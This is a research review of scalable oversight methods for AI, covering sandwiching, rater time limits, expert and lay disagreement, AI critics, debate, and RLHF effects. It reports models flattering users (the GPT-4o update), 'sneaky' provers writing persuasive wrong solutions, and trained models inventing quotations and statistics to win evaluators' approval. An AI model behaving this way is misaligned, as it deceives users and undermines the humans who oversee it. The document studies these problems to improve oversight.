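Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way for people to practice supervising AI systems that know more than they do. In this design, which Cotra calls sandwiching, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a second group, the experts. The first group tries to get reliable work out of the model, or to judge its work as well as the experts would, and the experts check the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get good health advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and doctors would then assess the advice. A method that works here might also work on future systems that no expert can check.

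Sandwiching compares uninformed judgments from non-experts with informed judgments from different people, the experts. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested an easier way to find non-experts by taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or withholding a relevant fact. If researchers chose at random who got this handicap, the two groups would have about the same tastes, so a difference between their verdicts would be much better evidence of error.

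Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with ten people answering multiple-choice questions. Five worked on exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other five worked under a five-minute limit, answering questions about 5,000-word stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. No experts took part, because the questions already had answer keys.

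Participants working alone got 57 percent of the exam questions and 49 percent of the story questions right, where guessing would get 25 percent. Published estimates are 90 percent for experts on the exams and 93.5 percent for readers with no time limit on the stories. Letting participants question an AI model closed more than half of the gap between their scores and these estimates on both sets of questions.

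The gaps depend partly on which participants were counted. The researchers left out the best participant on each task, because someone who already does better than the model can't stand in for a non-expert. Those two people scored 84 and 89 percent unaided, and including them would raise the averages to about 63 and 57 percent. The second got 89 percent in five minutes, so more time could have changed few of that person's answers. The 90 percent for experts is also only an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score.

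The participants were aware of how little they knew. Their average confidence was 54 percent on the exam questions and 38 percent on the stories, below their actual accuracy. An ordinary preference dataset wouldn't record that doubt. If a rater who was guessing switches after a longer look, they have resolved a doubt rather than corrected a belief.

### Time limits

The story questions are some of the most direct evidence that time matters, but the hurried and unhurried readers were different people working under different conditions. A better test would give raters the same pair of answers and randomly assign each rater one minute or ten. Researchers more often fix the limit and vary something else. Wen and colleagues, for example, set the limit at three or ten minutes depending on the task.

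In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school math problem was valid. They varied how they trained the model that wrote the solutions. When they rewarded it only for correct final answers, it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. So a hurried verdict depends on both how an answer is written and whether it is correct.

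To make the solutions easier to check, the researchers trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier scored highly, which had to be correct in its helpful role and incorrect in its sneaky role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, and repeated the process. Ideally, the helpful prover would produce only correct solutions, and the verifier would accept all of them and reject every incorrect one. In practice, the researchers aimed for a verifier that accepted most correct solutions and few incorrect ones.

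Over several rounds, the contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions. By the end they were about as accurate as they had been with the original model, although the new model solved many more problems. They got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

The model that wrote easier-to-check solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check, while keeping the same final answer.

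Rewriting an answer clearly could therefore partly substitute for giving raters more time. If raters accept a wrong solution but reject a clearer version of it, they probably missed the error the first time. However, the contractors judged whether solutions were valid, so their verdicts don't show which solutions they would have preferred.

Spending longer on a verdict doesn't always improve it. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged outputs whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. Comparing outputs side by side took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring them against a rubric developed by experts took 4.73 minutes. The faster method was better at recovering the known differences in quality. The two methods differ in more than time, so this doesn't show that the extra minutes did any harm, but it does suggest that how raters use their time matters.

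### What specialists notice

Laypeople can miss things in a supportive conversation that someone with clinical training would see. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. Two clinically trained annotators and 94 other adults checked the same replies for endorsement, which meant agreeing with the user's account of what caused a problem, agreeing with the user's judgment of other people, or intensifying the emotion.

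In 30 cases, both experts found a particular kind of endorsement in a reply. Most of the lay raters who saw the reply found it too in only 18 of those cases, or 60 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 42 to 75 percent. Lay raters were much better at noticing comfort, which they found in 86 percent of the cases that both experts had marked.

The lay raters also found replies in a friend's voice about as helpful as those in a therapist's (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). Across all of the study's roughly 9,000 replies, those in the friend's voice were 13 percentage points more likely to agree with the user's account of events. Chi and colleagues think helpfulness ratings miss this difference.

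The missed cases are reasonable evidence of a blind spot, but the equal ratings add little. If endorsements differed by the same 13 percentage points in the replies that people rated, and every rater had noticed each endorsement and taken off a full point for it, the friend's average would have fallen by only 0.13 points. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to half a point as equivalent. The experts' annotations also record only what each reply did, not whether it was good. As Chi and colleagues acknowledge, it can be right to take the side of someone who has been treated unfairly.

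Medical questions allow a more direct comparison, because laypeople and physicians can both rate the answers directly. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople liked all the chatbots about equally. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete, but they tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. The groups were small, but the ChatGPT result shows how a layperson could reasonably choose a worse answer because it is easier to understand and they may not know what it leaves out.

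Even specialists can miss errors in their own field. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to assess AI answers about the scientists' own papers. One answer, about testing a set of microphones, didn't mention the main early test. A model developer noted only that important details were missing, while the scientist saw that the answer also put the tests in the wrong order.

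The researchers then gave ten other scientists a list of common errors, which seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and bad citations. They might have found some of these just by looking again. Still, a scientist's first verdict on an answer about their own paper is evidently not always fully informed.

### Why experts may simply want something else

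Suppose a physician, Ines, judges the two answers about antibiotics. She knows what Marta knows and, like Marta, values accuracy at 2 points, but she values the warm tone at 1 point, while Marta values it at 3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, Marta picks the warm but wrong answer 73 percent of the time and Ines 27 percent. A study comparing people like Marta with physicians like Ines would find a gap of 46 points even though neither group is mistaken about anything.

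A gap between experts and laypeople is weaker evidence of error than one person's change of mind. When Joel reads the pharmacist's note and switches, his tastes are roughly the same as they were a minute earlier. A physician differs from a layperson in training and working habits, and is often thinking about what would be good for a patient, while the layperson may be thinking about what they would like to read.

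Experts give reasons that mix fact and taste. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of AI answers in their fields and explain their choices. One dietitian objected that an answer made a misleading claim about carbohydrates. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had.

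But experts also preferred answers that were shorter, more encouraging, or more likely to refer the reader to a professional. Someone who asks a chatbot because they can't afford a dietitian might reasonably give an answer no credit for recommending one.

The researchers also had GPT-4 and 20 laypeople choose between the same answers. GPT-4 agreed with laypeople 80 percent of the time in both fields, with dietitians 64 percent of the time, and with psychologists 60 percent of the time. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that it agreed more often with laypeople because developers train such models mostly on lay preferences.

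Dietitians differed from GPT-4 on 36 percent of choices and laypeople on 20 percent, so dietitians and laypeople must have differed from each other on between 16 and 56 percent. Dietitians differed among themselves on 25 percent. The two groups clearly didn't judge alike, but a layperson and a dietitian may not have disagreed much more often than two dietitians did.

To find out how much of the disagreement was error, researchers could show laypeople the dietitian's objection about carbohydrates and ask them to choose again.

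### When experts disagree with each other

People don't seem to agree on how to judge medical advice, at least in mental health. A commenter on Cotra's post had assumed they mostly do, and worried that sandwiching would therefore avoid the hardest questions about values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses using the same instructions. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on different aspects of quality and safety. Researchers usually want at least 0.40.

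A low figure can mean that the responses were about equally good, leaving little variation to detect. But some of the psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different priorities, including safety, keeping the person engaged, and attention to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings gives a compromise that may not match any psychiatrist's view of good care.

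The choice of expert can therefore decide whether laypeople look mistaken. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged the same 50 AI responses, and one found 52 percent appropriate while the other found 70 percent appropriate. Lay raters who approved 70 percent would look much too lenient compared with the first clinician and about right compared with the second.

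Experts can also find it hard to pass on what they know. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get a language model to predict how nine experts would score business proposals. Giving the model an expert's stated criteria as well as their background information made its predictions less accurate for seven of the nine. The method may partly explain this result, but if expertise is hard to put into words, it will also be hard to put into a note for a lay rater.

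The largest comparison of crowdworkers and experts comes from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, and *ResponseRank* (2025) says the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39 percent of the pairs. That figure includes disagreements between two experts or two crowdworkers, so it doesn't measure how much expertise changes the verdict.

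*Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that the two groups disagree substantially about individual pairs but rank the six models in the dataset in the same order. With ten models, however, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86 percent of the time. Two groups can also agree about which model is best overall while disagreeing about which answers are wrong, which matters because a reward model learns from the individual answers.

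Combining the groups can hide their differences altogether. MultiPref's standard labels follow the majority of the four annotators, so the result is a tie when both experts choose one answer and both crowdworkers choose the other. *ResponseRank* ignores ties in training and testing, as is common, so reward models are neither trained nor tested on the pairs where experts and crowdworkers split most clearly.

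### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced a disagreement of this kind before it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. According to OpenAI, its experienced model designers talked with the new model at length, in what they informally call "vibe checks", and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. But the trial with ordinary users, which tracked their ratings, their side-by-side choices and how they used the model, had come out positive.

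The automated tests also looked good, but none that OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. The launch finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model's behavior wasn't acceptable.

OpenAI's account only partly supports the claim that the experts recognized the flattery and the users missed it. The testers didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. They were experts in the sense that they knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI says their checks involve taste as well as judgment. Their unease could have been like Ines's dislike of the warm answer, which doesn't depend on knowing anything Marta doesn't.

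The account also does not show that users changed their minds. OpenAI reversed its own verdict after two days of monitoring use and reading feedback, but the people who complained may not have been the ones who had liked the model in the test. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality can suit them all.

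OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems like flattery, even when user tests look good. That should protect users who don't notice the flattery, but it will also overrule any who notice it and like it. OpenAI could have learned how many users were in each group by showing the people who gave the update a thumbs up how readily it agreed with someone who held the opposite view, then asking them to rate it again.

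## Do AI-written critiques and fact-checks correct raters or merely persuade them?

An AI model can critique far more answers than experts could review. Joel might read an AI-written critique of the answer that recommends antibiotics for his cold. As with the pharmacist's note, he might change his verdict because he understands the criticism or because he defers to it. But AI critics are wrong more often than pharmacists, and they can sound just as confident when they're wrong.

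### Critiques of summaries and code

In one of the early tests, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticize summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Raters listed as many faults in a summary as they could find, and some of them also saw eight critiques from the model. Some summaries contained a subtle fault that their human writers had included deliberately. Raters found this fault 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with the critiques.

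Raters might have accepted bad criticisms along with good ones, so the researchers had the writers of the misleading summaries check the criticisms. The writers considered 73 percent of the criticisms from unaided raters valid, and 71 percent of those from raters with help. Raters with help also made more criticisms, so by these figures, valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

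The critiques also lowered ratings. Raters without critiques gave model-written summaries an average of 5.6 out of 7, and raters with critiques gave them 4.9. Some of that drop presumably comes from faults that people would otherwise have missed. But eight criticisms and no praise might lower anyone's rating, even of a perfect summary. To measure this effect, the researchers would have had to show some raters invalid critiques of good summaries.

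In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug, so the researchers knew what a critic should find. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained on human ratings of critiques, caught many more of these bugs than other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

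CriticGPT also reported more trivial faults and more bugs that didn't exist. In another test, on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete or add comments. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques written by unaided contractors. Other contractors preferred these critiques to the unaided ones 60 percent of the time.

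A critic that raises more points tends to catch more real bugs but also to report more that don't exist. The researchers could adjust this balance by favoring longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which setting would lead to the best ratings.

One of their tests came close to comparing uninformed and informed verdicts. They had CriticGPT look for problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 percent got a similarly low rating.

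So having someone else rate the answers doesn't explain most of the low ratings. But the 24 percent apparently covers only answers CriticGPT had objected to, which probably had more faults than the rest. There was also no gold label, so some contractors may have marked down a good answer because the critique sounded convincing.

McAleese and colleagues did have a gold label in a smaller experiment, with less encouraging results. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was correct without running the code. Critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The critic, an early version, often missed the bugs. Even a better critic could leave a rater with reasons to reject both solutions, while RLHF requires a judgment of which is better.

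### The fact-checking study

Google DeepMind's fact-checking study gives much clearer evidence, because it separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which trained fact-checkers had labeled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It got 87.7 percent right, compared with 75.1 percent for unaided raters in the first wave.

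The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where at most 62 percent of usable runs agreed, the fact-checker was right 60.5 percent of the time, less often than people were. A developer would most want human judgment on sentences like these, so the researchers used them to test different kinds of help.

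| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Unaided accuracy is 69.3 percent in the paper's chart but 67.3 percent in its appendix, and the appendix figure matches the breakdown in the table. The 45 percent figure is an estimate based on the other figures in its row.

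Raters who saw only the evidence did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still where it was right, but they lost about as much where it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI, following it in cases where they would have done better alone.

These results supply a test for telling insight from deference. Raters who understand the help they get should follow good advice more readily than bad advice, while raters who merely defer should follow both equally. Some raters would have agreed with the AI anyway, so the test has to subtract the agreement they would have reached without help:

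$$\text{discrimination} = (h_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{right}}) - (h_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $h$ is the share of raters with help who give the same verdict as the AI, and $u$ is the share of unaided raters who do. The subscripts show whether the AI was right or wrong.

With the full fact-check, agreement with the AI rose from 71.3 to 86 percent where it was right, or roughly 15 points. Where it was wrong, agreement rose from 38.5 to about 55 percent, or roughly 17 points, if every incorrect judgment counts as agreeing with it. The discrimination score, which is the first increase minus the second, is therefore about −2. Agreement rose about as much where the AI was wrong as where it was right, as it would if raters were simply deferring.

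Raters who saw only the evidence didn't know the AI's verdict, but their agreement with it still rose by 8 points where the verdict was right and fell by 2.5 points where it was wrong. The discrimination score is 10.5, though the margin of error is probably several points. The quotations may have been useful even where the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the over-reliance. The instructions warned raters that the AI could be wrong, and raters spent longer on each sentence with any kind of help than without it. In a separate experiment, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent right. When the AI was wrong, those with the full fact-check still did much worse than unaided raters.

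The value of the help also depended on the raters' skill. In a later wave, raters with more practice judged 74.1 percent of the hard sentences correctly on their own. Showing them evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the full fact-check, including the AI's stated confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0 percent. Because these raters were already right more often, the AI had fewer mistakes to correct and more correct judgments to overturn.

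The most accurate labels came from using the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of raters elsewhere. These labels were 89.3 percent correct with unaided raters and 91.3 percent correct with raters who saw evidence, though practice may explain part of the difference.

### Better scores without better judgment

Raters can become more accurate without learning anything if they defer to a more accurate AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help with reviewing default judgments, which courts enter against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers gained more from the AI's correct recommendations than they lost from its incorrect ones. But the AI was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement they had to check, so they would also have improved by always following it. Reviewers also caught most of the AI's mistakes,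 which is better evidence that they were using their own judgment.

Deference may also explain part of the sandwiching result from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants did better on exam questions after talking to an AI model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed those conversations and found that participants were less likely to answer correctly if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. The paper suggests that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the model working alone, even if no one spotted a flaw in the model's reasoning. But harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so questioning the model could still have helped.

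Measuring accuracy alone can also miss deference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people adopted an AI's suggestion 77.0 percent of the time when it was right and 61.0 percent when it was wrong, yet the wrong suggestions didn't make them less accurate than people working alone. The questions were hard and had more than two possible answers, and people who rejected a wrong suggestion got only 28.9 percent right, so following bad advice may often have replaced one wrong answer with another.

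People may also judge an AI adviser by its past performance more than by its arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that earlier helpfulness made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human advisers. The advantage of arguing for the truth was clearest for human advisers. Trusting an adviser with a good record is sensible, but it means a changed verdict may be weak evidence about the answer the person was judging.

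### Planting wrong advice

The fact-checking study relied on mistakes that the AI happened to make, which tended to be on sentences that people also found difficult. Researchers can instead choose where the mistakes are, as Dong and colleagues did in their study of teaching videos. They secretly replaced some of the AI judge's scores with ones that were at least two points off, and analyzed the 26 replacements that an expert could recognize as wrong from the video.

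The experts rated their agreement with the AI's scores before deciding whether to revise their own. Agreement averaged 3.85 out of 5 for correct scores and 2.73 for planted errors. Experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and only 10 percent of the correct scores. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those four points off.

Judging by the direction of their revisions, the experts followed good advice from the AI about four times as often as bad advice. Where the AI was correct, they made good use of its score in 16 percent of all ratings. Where its score was planted, 17 percent of their revisions moved toward the wrong score and away from the correct one, which is less than 4 percent of all ratings. Revision rates alone would make the experts look deferential, because they revised 17 percent of their ratings where the AI was correct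 and 21 percent where its score was planted.

These experts may have been harder to mislead than the fact-checking raters. They had teaching experience, and they had watched the videos and recorded their own scores before seeing the AI's. The planted errors were also large, and the researchers had left out any that required outside knowledge to detect. Experts might have been less successful with errors an AI judge makes on its own.

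The AI judge also found a real error that all twelve experts had missed. A biology video described cells copying their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, but cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. One expert commented that they didn't know enough to judge this. If that expert had lowered the score on the AI's word alone, the new score would have been more accurate, but the expert still wouldn't have known whether the video was wrong. They could have found out by looking up meiosis in a textbook.

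### Debate between two AI advisers

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a human judge chooses between them. The judge can't just defer to the AI, because the two models disagree. If judges become more accurate, the debate must have given them some information about which answer is right. Researchers often compare debate with a setup where a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time.

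*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debates and single advisers on questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. When the advisers were human, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing a single adviser. With AI advisers, the figures were 78 and 80 percent, not a significant difference. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as the human ones and often repeated quotations, so the judges had less evidence.

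Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also recorded judges' verdicts before the AI assistance. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while a single adviser left it about the same (61.4 percent before, 60.0 percent after). Judges could question the advisers, who had scientific sources to cite.

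The single-adviser results show that people can have some ability to tell good advice from bad and still not benefit from advice. Judges switched their first verdict 74.7 percent of the time when an adviser correctly disagreed with it, and 50.7 percent of the time when the adviser was wrong to disagree. But their first verdicts were right more often than wrong, so there were more right verdicts to overturn than wrong ones to correct. Advisers who disagreed corrected about 62 wrong verdicts and overturned about 71 right ones.

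Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in the group given a debate and didn't improve in the group given a single adviser. Guessing would give 50 percent, and people who start below that and aren't sure of their answers will tend to improve if they simply answer again, which makes the debate result less impressive. The final gap between the two groups was about 9 points and could easily be chance, since each group probably had only 80 or 90 people, judging from the reported percentages.

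Carro and colleagues also tested for understanding by asking judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. For example, a judge might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then be asked about an accident in 2000. A judge who has merely memorized the winning answer shouldn't do better on the new question. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent on the related claim afterwards. The researchers describe this as a benefit that carries over, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

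Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a simpler version of debate, in which raters saw two AI fact-checks that reached opposite verdicts.

| | What the judges could consult | After a debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advisers | Quotations from a hidden story | 84% | Single adviser: 74% |
| The same study, AI advisers | Quotations from a hidden story | 78% | Single adviser: 80% |
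| Rahman and colleagues | Advisers' scientific sources | 63.2% → 70.1% | Single adviser: 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Advisers' arguments | 41.3% → 57.6% | Single adviser: 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Jain and colleagues | Two fact-checks and the web | 64.9% | No help: 67.3% |

Debate seems to help most when the advisers know something the judge doesn't and can show it. Carro and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work. Debates helped when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, but short debates without full access to the text didn't help people answer reading questions. When debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web themselves, so the two fact-checks may have offered little they couldn't find.

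The debaters' skill also affects judges' accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated. But according to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the same work, judges who heard from a single adviser agreed more with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. A persuasive adviser with no opponent can also leave out inconvenient facts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors under single human advisers came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

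The format may also explain the fact-checking result. Jain and colleagues point out that they hadn't trained their AI to argue for both sides, and that raters had twice as much text to read as with any other kind of help. Raters may have ignored it. But unlike a single full fact-check, the two opposing fact-checks didn't cause over-reliance.

Recchia and colleagues found something similar when they had people talk to an AI model that was right 75 percent of the time. Reading arguments for both answers first didn't improve people's accuracy overall, but it did improve their accuracy on questions the model got wrong. Reading both sides may therefore help protect people from bad advice.

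### Help that can diagnose a mistake

AI help can improve a dataset without showing why raters changed their verdicts. Finding out why requires giving raters evidence they can check for themselves. Joel could follow a link to a health service's page about colds and see whether it recommends antibiotics, whereas an AI's statement that the answer is "medically inaccurate" would give him nothing to check.

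*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the reliability of a check using two error rates: how often the check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If each rate is 10 percent, a false claim gets past one check at most 20 percent of the time, and past three independent checks less than 1 percent of the time. But real checks are rarely independent, because a rater who misreads one source may misread the next in the same way.

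Raters also have to look for evidence against the answer. In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people researched an AI model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Giving raters specific passages relevant to the disputed claim, without a verdict, would make it harder for them to find only what they expected.

Asking raters to record a verdict before they see an AI-written critique or fact-check shows which of them changed their minds, though some may then defend their original choice. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance.

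Some of the AI critiques and fact-checks shown to raters should be wrong, but as detailed and confident as the correct ones. If raters can recognize the wrong ones by their clumsy writing, rejecting them doesn't show that raters noticed the errors. Researchers should also compare each kind of help with a baseline from unaided raters, who already agree at different rates with the verdict of a wrong critique of a good answer and that of a right critique of a bad one. This method only works where researchers know the right answer, so it can't test AI advice on questions that no human can check.

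Even a high discrimination score would only show that raters can tell good advice from bad. Marta could read an accurate critique of the warm answer, agree with all of it and still prefer that answer.

Too much wrong help could teach raters to distrust every critique, and too little would leave few cases to analyze. If the same raters also produce training data, developers should discard the verdicts they give after planted advice, or the reward model will learn from mistakes that the researchers caused.

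## Did training on human feedback make raters accept more wrong answers?

If raters sometimes approve wrong answers by mistake, training a model on their approval could teach it to write wrong answers that more people will approve. Testing this requires comparing how many of a model's wrong answers people accept before and after training. Wen and colleagues made this comparison in a study published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their study is still the most direct evidence on the question, although other researchers have since found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues trained the models.

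### Two tasks and three rewards

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) and come from QuALITY, a collection whose answer key is based on the judgment of three to five people with no time limit. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests.

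Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's ratings of arguments about similar passages. The other learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, so it reflected what people generally like in chatbot answers.

For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate the evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The imitation was fairly good: the rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators', compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 between evaluators and the full set of tests. Still, the programming model learned only from imitated human feedback.

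Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading answers and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly in training, cheated or were careless. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The programming bonuses were also higher for correct verdicts.

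### More approval, but no more right answers

Evaluators approved of more answers after training in all three cases, although the share of right answers barely changed.

| | Reading, reward from ratings of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
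| **Rise in false positive rate (points)** | **24.1** | **23.5** | **18.3** |
| Rise in overall approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Incorrect verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in Wen and colleagues' abstract are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted 50 to 62 percent more wrong answers after training than before. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward used for the reading task, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

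The other figures suggest that evaluators accepted more wrong answers without becoming more generous toward every answer. Accepting another wrong answer adds one approval and one error, while rejecting another right answer adds one error and removes one approval. In the programming task, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all of the new errors were wrong programs that evaluators accepted, and they rejected correct programs about as often as before. The same arithmetic for the Chatbot Arena reward gives 8.4 points more wrong answers accepted and 1 point fewer right answers rejected. With the other reading reward, evaluators accepted more wrong answers and also rejected more right ones.

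The researchers chose 200 of the 250 questions in each setting so that both versions were right or both were wrong, in about equal numbers. Each false positive rate is therefore based on only roughly 100 wrong answers, and each rise has a margin of error of about 13 points, or somewhat more because the same people judged many answers. But error rates rose for 71 percent of evaluators with the first reading reward, 76 percent with the second, and nine of the ten programmers, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible evaluators. The programming result is the least certain, with a p-value of 0.049.

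The evaluators also did not seem to be trying less hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both versions of the model. They spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. They were often confident in their mistakes, and after the model was trained they marked more of the wrong reading answers "correct" with 100 percent confidence.

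To check whether the flawed rewards were responsible, the researchers also trained models on true correctness and had evaluators judge 160 of the 250 questions. These models gave more right answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. For programming, evaluators also became more confident and better at knowing when they were right. The reading result is harder to interpret because this training did nothing to improve the model's explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered "unsure". An "unsure" counts as not accepting the answer, so evaluators may have accepted few wrong answers partly because few answers, right or wrong, convinced them.

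### How the wrong answers convinced people

The reading model invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing. For example, one question asked about the effect of redirecting money toward open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more funds. The earlier version gave a vague argument, while the later one made up quotations with dollar estimates of the economic benefits. An evaluator agreed with the later version because of the statistics.

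The trained model also used real evidence more persuasively. In one story, beings called Belphins were actually robots, but the model said they were aliens and quoted lines that made them sound like an alien race. An evaluator found these lines conclusive. Before training, the model had also called them aliens, but an evaluator noticed that its quotation didn't rule out robots.

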